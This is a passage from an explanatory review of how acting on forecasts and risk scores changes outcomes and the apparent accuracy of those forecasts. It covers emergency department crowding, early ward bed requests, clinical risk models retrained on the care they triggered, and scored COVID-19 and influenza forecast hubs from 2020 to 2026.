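Aram and colleagues trained the forecasting model on simulated hours without the protocol. Its forecasts therefore estimate what would happen if nobody acted, which is what staff need to know when deciding whether to act. A real hospital can't easily train a model this way, because its staff already respond when the waiting room fills up and may have cut short the worst surges in its records.

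Even in the simulation, the separation no longer holds once the protocol is in use. The model makes each forecast from the previous 48 hours of waiting counts, which then include hours with extra beds and nurses. Its training data contained no such hours.

Acting on the forecasts reduced the time spent above the threshold by about 5 per cent when the threshold was two standard deviations above the recent average, and by about 21 per cent when it was one standard deviation above. The protocol started more often but usually ran for less time. At the two-standard-deviation threshold, patients' average stay fell by about four minutes and their average wait by less than one minute. Neither difference was statistically significant at any threshold.

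Time above the threshold is a questionable measure of success because the threshold depends on the previous 48 hours. If the recent average is 18 people waiting and the standard deviation is 10, a threshold two standard deviations above the average is 38. If early action reduces the average to 16 and the standard deviation to 7, the threshold falls to 30. Thirty-three people waiting would then count as overcrowding only in the department that had improved. A department that is always full would seldom exceed its threshold.

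The proactive version also starts the protocol without a forecast if the number of patients waiting has been rising for four hours and more than 80 per cent of treatment rooms are in use. The simulation therefore tests the effect of acting earlier, whether or not a forecast prompts it, so some of the benefit might be available without machine learning.

Real waiting rooms are also harder to predict than simulated ones. The model in the simulation was off by 2.5 patients on average. *An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports an average error of 4.2 patients for the best six-hour model on actual hospital records, in which an average of 18 people were waiting. In the most extreme hours, three standard deviations above average, the error was 15.6, so forecasts were least accurate when the hospital most needed them. Rare events are hard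 for any model to predict, but staff responses to earlier surges may have made these hours even harder.

### Requesting ward beds early

Admitted patients often wait in the emergency department until a ward bed is ready, which is called boarding. Staff normally request the bed after a physician decides to admit the patient. In *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*, Cheng, Argon and colleagues (2026) simulated requesting beds earlier, based on each patient's predicted chance of admission.

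The simplest version adds up these chances every hour. If 20 patients each have an 8.5 per cent chance of admission and 10 others each have a 57.7 per cent chance, the hospital can expect to admit about 7.5 of them. If it has already requested five beds, it requests two or three more. The forecast can be quite accurate for the group even when nobody knows which patients will need the beds.

Under current practice, the average simulated patient stayed in the emergency department for 407 minutes, and admitted patients boarded for 248 minutes. The simple version cut these times to 349 and 96 minutes, with prepared beds standing empty for an average of 35 minutes. Requesting a bed for every arriving patient cut boarding further, to 77 minutes, but left prepared beds empty for almost six hours.

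Cheng and colleagues also tested three methods that account for how soon patients and beds will be ready. These methods reduced boarding by 30 to 70 per cent and the average stay for all emergency patients by 6 to 15 per cent, depending on how heavily managers weighed empty beds against boarding. The best trade-off generally came from a method that plans eight hours ahead and balances the harm of requesting too many beds against the harm of requesting too few. A reinforcement learning method, trained by trial and error in the simulation, produced a steadier flow of requests.

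The gains depend on beds being interchangeable between patients. In Cheng and colleagues' partner health system, the share of admitted emergency patients who went to general medicine, where beds are most interchangeable, ranged from 16 per cent at a specialised academic hospital to 70 per cent at a large non-academic one. Early requests still helped in their simulations where only some beds were interchangeable.

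Early bed requests change boarding time and the census by design, so a hospital should not retrain a boarding forecast on the new records without accounting for those requests. Early requests may also affect admissions, because a physician who is unsure about a patient may be more willing to admit them when a bed is waiting. The admission forecast would then be partly self-fulfilling, and retraining it could lead to requests for still more beds. The simulation can't show this effect because it assigns each patient to admission or discharge on arrival.

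Yang, Feelders and Siebes (2026), in *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions*, add up individual risks in a similar way to plan intensive care staffing. Their model predicts which patients will need drugs to raise their blood pressure within 24 hours. If each of 30 patients has a 20 per cent chance, the expected number is six. The method adds a margin of 1.28 standard deviations for uncertainty, which would mean preparing for nine. (It also adjusts the individual risks before adding them up.)

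In tests on recorded patients, the full method reduced staff shortages by 28 per cent compared with planning for the expected number alone, at an 18 per cent higher staffing cost. But these patients had already been treated, so the number of nurses the method scheduled could not affect their care. In a working unit, extra nurses might prevent some patients from deteriorating, which would lower the recorded demand, or notice sooner that a patient needs the drugs, which could raise it.

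### What hospitals and vendors report

Park and Newbold cite an American Hospital Association survey in which the share of US hospitals using predictive AI for scheduling rose from 51 per cent in 2023 to 67 per cent in 2024. The newest products combine several forecasts with advice. *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026) describes software announced in September 2026 that forecasts shortages of hospital capacity up to 72 hours ahead. The software also estimates each patient's discharge date, updates it hourly and recommends actions to nurses and unit managers. Duke Health and The Queen's Health Systems are due to be the first to use it.

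Acting on these forecasts could change how accurate they appear. If the software predicts that a patient will leave on Thursday, staff may arrange the last scan for Wednesday so that the patient can leave on time. The prediction then comes true partly because staff acted on it. If the software predicts a shortage of eight beds, staff may speed up discharges and prevent the shortage, which makes the forecast look wrong.

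Reports of success often compare results from before and after the hospital introduced the tool. King Faisal Specialist Hospital's *KFSH Forecasts Emergency Demand 24 Hours Ahead with AI* (2026) announces a 42 per cent fall in waiting times to see a physician. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the forecasts from the effects of new physicians, a change in arrivals or a reorganised department.

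Hospitals may also adopt a tool when they are performing unusually badly. Suppose waits at a hospital normally average 50 minutes but have risen to 70 when it starts using forecasts. If waits then return to normal for unrelated reasons, the hospital can report a 29 per cent fall. A shorter wait for a physician might also leave the total stay unchanged, for example if patients briefly see a physician at the door but then wait longer for tests.

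In England, the published figures mostly cover use and accuracy. DSIT (2025), the UK government's technology department, counted 170 people a month using the NHS tool that forecasts emergency attendance, an average of three or four in each of the 50 organisations using it. The tool was available to every hospital trust in the country. NHS England reported that its admissions tool, developed with nine pilot trusts, was about twice as accurate as a baseline model. That is a good reason to prefer the tool to the baseline, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts changed anyone's decisions.

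Independent evaluations are rarer and harder to carry out. Bradford Royal Infirmary in northern England opened a command centre in November 2019, where staff use live data to manage beds and patient flow. The supplier, GE HealthCare, promised shorter waits with advanced analytics and machine learning in *Bradford Teaching Hospitals Set to Transform Care with Command Centre* (2019). Mebrahtu (2023) studied patient safety there with an interrupted time series, a method that estimates the trend before a change and checks whether results depart from it afterwards, and included hospitals in nearby Calderdale and Huddersfield for comparison. Deaths and readmissions at Bradford improved only marginally.

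The study covered January 2018 to August 2021, so COVID-19 disrupted most of the period after the centre opened. The comparison hospitals are useful only if the pandemic affected them in much the same way. The centre also introduced live displays and a central team along with its predictive software, so even a large improvement would not have shown that the forecasts caused it. To test the forecasts' effect, a hospital would have to withhold them on some days and keep everything else the same.

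## Patient risk scores retrained on the care they triggered

Researchers have been able to study feedback more closely in patient risk scores than in forecasts of crowding, because patient scores can be checked against more outcomes. A staffing forecast has one outcome per shift, while a score that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, return after discharge or die has thousands a year. The medical record stores each of these alongside the patient's test results and treatment.

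Detailed records don't remove the problem. If a score flags a patient as at risk of dying and doctors save her, the record shows dangerous test results followed by survival. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this a label inversion, because the label (the recorded outcome a model learns from) is the opposite of what it would have been without the score. A model retrained on many such records learns that the test results are less dangerous than they are.

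### How a harmful score can look accurate

Hospitals often judge a score by its discrimination, usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a score can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. Their example is radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond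 better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

In an invented example, a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the hospital gave everyone radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survived for six months. Without it, 68 and 30 would have survived. The model, fitted to the old records, predicts survival of 70 and 50 per cent, and the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60 per cent. Survival stays at 70 in the slow-growing group but falls from 50 to 30 in the fast-growing group.

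Before the change, 120 patients survived and 80 died, giving 9,600 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The survivor had the higher score in 3,500 pairs and the same score in 4,600, so the AUC was (3,500 + 2,300)/9,600, or 0.60. After the change, 100 survived and 100 died. The survivor had the higher score in 4,900 of the 10,000 pairs and the same score in 4,200, so the AUC was 0.70. The model looked more accurate because 20 more patients had died. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have spared as many patients the side effects, with two extra deaths instead of 20.

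The AUC rises whenever the difference in outcomes between the two groups widens. Since the score changes treatment for only one group, anyone who knows how the hospital treated patients before can work out whether that group gained or lost:

| Who gets treatment under the score | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
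| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' numerical experiments, harmful scores could raise the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatments helped on average and had no extreme effects.

The table assumes two kinds of patient, in the same proportions before and after the score is introduced, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or nobody. Few hospitals are like this, since doctors usually treat some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking a score that a hospital has already put into use without a proper evaluation. For a new score, they recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to it.

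### What calibration can and can't detect

Checking calibration reveals the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 50 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30 per cent did. But a hospital that requires good calibration both before and after it starts using a score will reject every score that changes outcomes in this setting.

If the model is calibrated on the old records, its prediction for each group equals that group's outcome under the old treatment. If it is still calibrated in use, the same prediction also equals the outcome under the new treatment, so the two outcomes are equal. Either the group's treatment didn't change or the change made no difference. With more kinds of patient, a score could stay calibrated while helping some patients and harming others with the same score, provided the effects cancelled out.

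Such a score can still be useful for telling patients what to expect, but it hasn't improved anyone's treatment.

Retraining the radiotherapy model makes the harm harder to see. When fitted to the new records, the model predicts 70 and 30 per cent survival, and the hospital keeps treating only slow-growing tumours. The retrained model is calibrated on its training data and stays calibrated in use because it leaves the harmful policy in place. It is also performatively stable, so further retraining won't change it.

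*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) describes a similar spiral. A hypothetical hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 per cent chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital stops offering them ECMO and they die. When analysts retrain the model five years later, it predicts a zero per cent chance. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of these patients, but the hospital's records can't show this because no such patients received it.

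### Refitting a score that prevents harm

Retraining also causes problems when the score works well. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) consider a score for emergency hospital admission. One of its inputs is whether the patient takes a drug that raises the risk. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, which prevents admissions. Analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original characteristics and later outcomes, and this score underestimates the drug's danger.

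Suppose 30 per cent of patients on the drug would be admitted, compared with 10 per cent of similar patients not taking it. The score prompts doctors to stop the drug for 80 of every 100 patients who take it. Eight of those 80 are still admitted, as are six of the 20 who stay on the drug. The retrained score therefore gives a 14 per cent risk to anyone who arrives on the drug, so the drug appears to add 4 percentage points instead of 20. If the hospital switches to the retrained score and doctors then leave patients on the drug, their risk goes back to 30 per cent.

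The new score correctly estimates the risk for patients whose doctors have seen the old score, but the hospital is about to take the old score away. The analysts could avoid the error here if they also knew which patients had stopped the drug. But a doctor may respond to a score in ways that nobody records, such as checking on the patient more often.

Liley and colleagues prove that a repeatedly updated risk score can settle on one value or alternate between two, as the influenza forecasts did. Even when the score settles, using it doesn't generally prevent as many bad outcomes as the same resources could. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce a score that performs worse in use, so a hospital might reject the better method.

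Another option they examine is to keep the old score and add the new one. Doctors first act on the old score, then use the new one to find patients who are still at risk. In the drug example, the new score's 14 per cent would be correct, because doctors would still stop the drug for 80 patients in 100. But the hospital would have to keep every earlier score running and pay for another round of interventions with each update. In some of their simulations, this method also made the scores behave chaotically.

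### Simulated retraining in intensive care

Vaid and colleagues estimated how much accuracy models could lose when retrained, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained models and then changed some recorded outcomes, as if doctors had acted on the predictions. In the first simulation, they divided the Boston records into ten periods and retrained a mortality model after each one. They set every version to flag 90 per cent of the patients who died, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged.

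When doctors prevented 5 per cent of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, the lowest rate simulated, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining. Among 1,000 survivors, that would raise false alarms from 560 to 730. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Losses levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 without feedback, 0.48 when doctors prevented 5 per cent of predicted deaths and 0.41 when they prevented half, so most of the loss appeared at the lowest rate.

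This effect is surprisingly large for so few saved patients, and another assumption probably explains part of it. In the simulation, staff also neglect patients whom the model correctly labels as low-risk, and 1 per cent of these patients die as a result. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model, using it prevents four or five deaths, while neglect adds about four. The added deaths are among patients who looked well, so a retrained model has to flag many more people to catch 90 per cent of deaths. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but these figures include the effect of neglect.

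They also simulated two models that predict different outcomes. A model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury will also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed. Of 1,074 deaths in the New York training records, 404 were linked to kidney injury. Preventing 5 per cent of the injuries that the kidney model correctly predicted changed only 18 death records, but it lowered the specificity of a new mortality model from 0.63 to 0.58. Preventing half of these injuries changed 185 death records and lowered specificity to 0.54. A hospital's use of a kidney model could therefore contaminate the training data for its first mortality model.

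When both models ran at once and doctors acted on 75 per cent of correct predictions, effective accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. These falls follow almost entirely from the simulation's rule that once doctors acted on one model's prediction, the other model's prediction for that patient was invalid. The rule invalidated 25 per cent of the kidney predictions and 30 per cent of the mortality predictions, and accuracy fell by about the same proportions. In reality, a patient's risk of kidney injury might hardly change after doctors respond to a mortality warning.

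ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, specificity fell by 9 to 39 per cent after one retraining and by 8 to 15 per cent for a new model built after another had been in use. These are relative losses, so the fall from 0.44 to 0.27 counts as 39 per cent.

Vaid and colleagues tried either dropping patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction or adding an input that marked these patients. Neither remedy fully restored performance. Dropping these patients removes many of the sickest people from the data, and retrained models tended to rely too heavily on the added input.

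*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates the opposite kind of feedback, in which a wrong prediction of death leads doctors to give only palliative care and the patient dies. They used 31,269 intensive care records and started with a model that wrongly predicted death for 20 per cent of survivors. This false positive rate kept rising as they retrained the model on the altered outcomes, but the AUC stayed about the same because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. Its cut-off had moved, so it predicted death for more of them.

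A model trained on the earliest records and never updated did much worse than a regularly updated one when there was no feedback, but better when there was. Retraining on only the most recent year, which can be a good way to adapt to new conditions, was among the worst methods because it discarded the older, unaffected records. The false positive rate rose much less when the simulated doctors sometimes ignored the model.

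These simulations use data from real patients, but programmed rules decide whom the model saves or harms. For their main results, Adam and colleagues assume that doctors follow every false prediction of death and that every such patient then dies, which Vaid and colleagues criticize as unrealistic. The simulations are good evidence that retraining can damage a score, but they don't show how much damage it does in a working hospital.

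### Evidence from scores in use

There is much less evidence from scores in live use. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* (2026) reports that a model for predicting death after surgery had a modestly lower AUC in live use than in its original test, and that some clinicians changed care in response to it. But the original data included outpatients and inpatients, while the new test covered only inpatients. Patients who resemble each other are harder to rank, so the AUC could have fallen even if nobody had acted on the model. Clinicians also used the model in only some cases, which limits how much feedback there could have been.

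*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates extra treatments for patients flagged by a published model based on health records. As these treatments became more common and more effective, the model's measured AUC fell sharply, although the model did not change. In a separate simulation, a rise of 16 percentage points in the share of patients treated made measured sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model flags) about 40 per cent too low.

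They propose correcting the measurements by adding back the cases that treatment prevented. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others deteriorate. The model seems to have flagged 20 of 30 cases, or 67 per cent, and 20 per cent of its alerts appear correct. If the extra treatment prevented another 20 cases among the flagged patients, the model flagged 40 of 50 cases, or 80 per cent, and 40 per cent of its alerts were correct.

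The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires an estimate of how many cases the treatment prevented. An estimate from ordinary records can be wrong because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, which can make a treatment look harmful. Analysts have to assume they have measured everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and they cannot confirm this from the records.

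### Telling feedback from drift

A score can also lose accuracy because of drift, meaning changes in patients, treatments or record-keeping that would have happened without the score. (Balcarcel and colleagues instead use "model drift" for the effects of feedback.) Drift can look identical to successful prevention. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes models of kidney injury that researchers fitted to US veterans' hospital records from 2003 and tested on records up to 2012. The models increasingly overestimated risk, while their discrimination stayed fairly stable. The test used stored records, so doctors' responses to the predictions can't explain the change.

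EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated the risk in Britain and Ireland. Across 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent, while actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent. Surgeons may have been accepting riskier patients because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved.

The usual remedy for drift is to update the model. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) recommends that hospitals monitor their models continuously and update them when performance falls. This makes sense if, for example, better surgery has permanently lowered everyone's risk. But if risk fell because doctors acted on the score, updating could lower the scores of patients who still need that care. Liley and colleagues say naive updating treats the effects of intervention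 as drift.

Several checks can help to distinguish feedback from drift. Feedback can't begin before staff start using the score, and it should be strongest in the units that use it most. Drift often also affects units without the score. Changes in the patients may show up in data recorded before anyone sees a score. In the veterans' hospitals, for example, patients became older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer.

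Patients who don't trigger an alert provide another check. If a score affects care only through its alerts, it can't change these patients' outcomes, so a change in their outcomes suggests drift. Suppose a hospital sends an alert when predicted risk exceeds 30 per cent. Before the alerts were turned on, 27 per cent of patients with scores just below this threshold deteriorated, as did 32 per cent of those just above it. Afterwards, the figures were 27 and 20 per cent. A general improvement in care would probably have lowered both, so the alerts are the likelier explanation. This check fails if doctors respond to the score itself, or if nurses take time from other patients to attend to those with alerts.

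The hospital also has to decide whether to monitor how well the score predicts outcomes under current care or how well it would predict them if nobody acted on it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that once a model influences care, this has to be treated as a causal question. The hospital can measure the first kind of accuracy directly from ordinary records, but measuring the second requires either strong assumptions or a holdout group of patients for whom staff don't see or act on the score.

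### When lower accuracy is a good sign

In the earlier readmission example, with 100 patients in each risk group, successful follow-up care lowers the score's AUC from 0.62 to 0.50. This is no better than chance, even though the care triggered by the score prevented 20 readmissions.

Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, and doctors prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone. They suggest checking how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. Poor measured accuracy may be a reason to use the model more widely if clinicians usually follow them, but if they rarely do, prevention can't explain much of the error.

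To explain the missing cases, the treatment must be effective enough as well as frequently used. Suppose a model predicts 40 cases of low blood pressure among 100 flagged patients, and only 20 occur. If half of the flagged patients received extra treatment, and trials show that it prevents a quarter of cases, it would have prevented about five. The other 15 missing cases need a different explanation, such as drift or a model that overestimated the risk from the start.

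## The scored record of epidemic forecasts, 2020 to 2026

Epidemic forecasts are much better documented publicly than patient risk scores. Many research teams submit theirs to a forecast hub, a project that collects forecasts in one format, scores them and combines them. The hub stores each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody can improve it with hindsight.

The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, describe how it worked. Each week, teams forecast how many deaths each state would report in each of the next four weeks. They gave every forecast as 23 quantiles, which are values the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. For example, a 25 per cent quantile of 470 and a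 75 per cent quantile of 530 form a 50 per cent interval from 470 to 530.

The hub then combined the submissions into an ensemble. From July 2020, it took the median of the teams' values at each quantile. If three teams submitted 400, 500 and 900, the ensemble used 500, so a single extreme model had little influence.

The hub asked for unconditional forecasts, but most teams assumed a particular course for policy and behaviour. Only seven of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated explicitly assumed that distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

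Hubs for other diseases and countries have adopted much the same format, and some now share software. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes that software and cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories said predictive modelling would help them make decisions in the next public health emergency.

### Scoring a forecast against last week's number

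Most hubs grade forecasts by the weighted interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain in detail. Each interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 50 per cent interval, the penalty is four times the distance by which it missed. For a 95 per cent interval it is 40 times the distance, because such misses should be rare. The US hub combined 11 intervals with the error of the median forecast. With only one 50 per cent interval, the formula is

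score = ⅔ × (½ × error of the median + ¼ × interval score)

Suppose a region had 440 influenza admissions last week. A model forecasts a median of 500 for this week, with a 50 per cent interval from 470 to 530, and hospitals admit 560. The median is off by 60. The interval is 60 wide, and the outcome is 30 above its upper end. A miss is multiplied by 4 for a 50 per cent interval, so the interval's score is 60 + 4 × 30 = 180. With only one interval, the weighted interval score is two-thirds of the sum of half the median's error and a quarter of the interval's score, or ⅔ × (30 + 45) = 50.

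Hubs compare this score with that of a baseline that repeats last week's number, with a range based on past week-to-week changes. Here the baseline forecasts 440, with an interval from 380 to 500, and scores 100, so the model's relative score is 50/100, or 0.5. A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

A week later, the epidemic turns. The model expects another rise of 60, the baseline repeats 560, and hospitals admit 530.

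| | Median forecast | 50 per cent interval | Admissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week, model | 500 | 470–530 | 560 | 50 |
| First week, baseline | 440 | 380–500 | 560 | 100 |
| Second week, model | 620 | 590–650 | 530 | 80 |
| Second week, baseline | 560 | 500–620 | 530 | 30 |

The model and the baseline both average 65 over the two weeks, so one missed turn has cancelled the model's whole advantage. (Hubs also adjust relative scores because teams don't all forecast the same places and weeks.)

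Earlier influenza challenges used a logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The weighted interval score also rewards forecasts for being close. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has an expected value of 60 and a wide range, and the second has an expected value of 80 and a narrower range. The first gets a slightly better logarithmic score because its wide range gave 190 a little more probability. The second gets a better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better. If the count were hospital beds needed, the second forecast would have led to better preparation, though still with far too few beds.

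### COVID-19 deaths and cases in the United States

Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble had a relative score of 0.61, so its error was 39 per cent lower than the baseline's. Of the 26 other models, 17 also beat the baseline, but only the ensemble did so in every location. The ensemble was rarely the best model for a particular week and place, but it was in the top half more than three quarters of the time.

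Most teams were overconfident. The ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained the outcome 90 per cent of the time, while the least reliable model's contained it only 31 per cent. Errors were about 76 per cent larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at 20 weeks were roughly three to four times those at one week.

Forecasts of reported cases did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline at the state level. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the 95 per cent prediction intervals. In November 2020, fewer than half fell within even the ensemble's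 intervals for the following week.

The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it posted had the worst scores of the period, and in most places the reported cases fell outside the 95 per cent intervals at every forecast horizon.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that deaths were easier to forecast than cases because a rise in cases signals a coming rise in deaths, while ordinary surveillance provides no clear early sign of a rise in cases. Feedback could also contribute, because precautions prompted by a forecast can reduce reported cases within two or three weeks but take longer to reduce deaths.

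### The European hubs

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub covered 32 countries. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated its first year, from March 2021. The hub's ensemble did better than 83 per cent of the participating models' forecasts of cases and 91 per cent of their forecasts of deaths. Its case forecasts got worse at longer horizons, while its death forecasts performed about equally well up to four weeks ahead.

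A smaller hub for Germany and Poland in the autumn of 2020 shows the same contrast in more detail. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, published their evaluation plan in advance and then collected forecasts from 13 teams over ten weeks. For German cases one week ahead, the median ensemble's score was 38 per cent lower than that of a baseline that repeated the last count, but two weeks ahead it was only 2 per cent lower. For German deaths, it was 49 per cent lower at one week and 58 per cent lower at two.

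Much of the difficulty in forecasting cases came from events after the forecasts were made. On 19 October 2020, the models' forecasts for Germany ranged from a return to earlier low levels to exponential growth. Several had correctly identified the upward trend, but the curve then flattened, presumably because of a partial lockdown and new testing rules. A model could therefore be right about how fast the virus was spreading in October and still be badly wrong about November. The testing rules also made the forecasts harder to judge, because they changed how many infections were reported as cases.

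### Why hubs forecast only a few weeks ahead

Bracher and colleagues focused their evaluation on forecasts one and two weeks ahead because unforeseen changes in public health measures should have little effect over such short periods. A lockdown that a government imposes because of a forecast is one such change, so a short horizon also limits feedback.

The reason is that a decision takes time to affect the data. A government needs days to agree on a restriction, and people already infected still have to fall ill, get tested and appear in the statistics. Most people whose deaths are reported in the two weeks after a forecast were already infected when it came out. This may partly explain why the German ensemble kept its advantage for deaths but lost it for cases.

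Some responses are faster, because people can decide to get tested or stay away from a hospital on the day they read a forecast. A short horizon also makes a forecast less useful. A hospital can call in nurses with a week's warning, but an agency that wants to prevent a surge usually needs longer. If the agency gets enough warning and prevents the surge, the forecast will be wrong.

### Projections that outlived their assumptions

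US agencies and modelling teams set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub in December 2020 to make longer-range projections. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* reports that the hub had completed 16 rounds of projections, which looked between three months and two years ahead. Each round usually varied two factors, such as vaccination and a new variant, with two possibilities for each. Every team made projections for all four resulting scenarios. Vaccination was a factor in 11 of the 16 rounds.

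*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant invalidated key assumptions. While the assumptions held, the ensemble was more reliable than any single model, and its intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should.

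The 22 weeks are good evidence that variants limited how long projections stayed relevant. They are much weaker evidence about feedback, because people who read a projection and then see fewer friends can change the outcome without invalidating any stated assumption.

The CDC also publishes a broader outlook before each winter. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the combined peak of the respiratory diseases it covered was within the range predicted in August 2025, but the individual diseases did not behave as CDC's experts had expected. Errors for different diseases can partly cancel out, so a forecast of total demand for beds may be more accurate than a forecast of influenza alone.

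### Influenza forecasts up to 2026

The CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, predates the COVID-19 hubs and has run every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when little influenza circulated. When it resumed, it switched from forecasting the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness to forecasting hospital admissions. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did so in 2022–23.

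CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers forecasts that teams submitted between November 2025 and May 2026. Thirty-four teams contributed 53 models, 39 of which had enough forecasts to be ranked. The ensemble came seventh and was one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. Shamsi (2026) reports in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's AI model came first.

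The ensemble still failed when admissions changed quickly. Admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. The ensemble's 50 and 95 per cent intervals missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared types of model over ten earlier seasons, up to 2024–25, and found that none was consistently best. Google's first place therefore does not show that AI models in general forecast influenza better. The CDC sorts models into statistical, mechanistic (which represent how infection spreads), AI or machine learning, and ensemble models. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning models at forecasting doctor visits, but there was no consistent difference for hospital admissions. The CDC's ensemble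 was among the top models every year. Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to be more accurate, perhaps because practice helps or because weaker teams drop out, although the link was statistically significant in only four seasons.

Evidence on ensembles from Europe's newer forecasting hubs is mixed. RespiCast, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023, forecasts doctor visits for respiratory illness in 26 countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) reports that over two winters its ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds.

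*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany* (Schienle, 2026) describes a system launched for the winter of 2024–25, in which eight models forecast doctor visits for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Most of the models beat simple benchmarks, and their prediction intervals were generally well calibrated. The ensemble, which combined the models' forecasts, was among the best performers but did not consistently beat the individual models.

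The German models performed worst around the peak. Many predicted a curve that was too flat and turned down too early, for instance putting the peak of severe infections in late January when it came in mid-February. *Integrating Nowcasts into an Ensemble of Data-Driven Forecasting Models for SARI Hospitalizations*, which tested an earlier version on past data, found a similar weakness in a season with an unusual double peak.

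### Explaining the errors at turning points

All of these records show larger errors when an epidemic changes speed or direction. US models generally predicted too few COVID-19 deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained the outcome less than 80 per cent of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained it at least 95 per cent of the time but were very wide.

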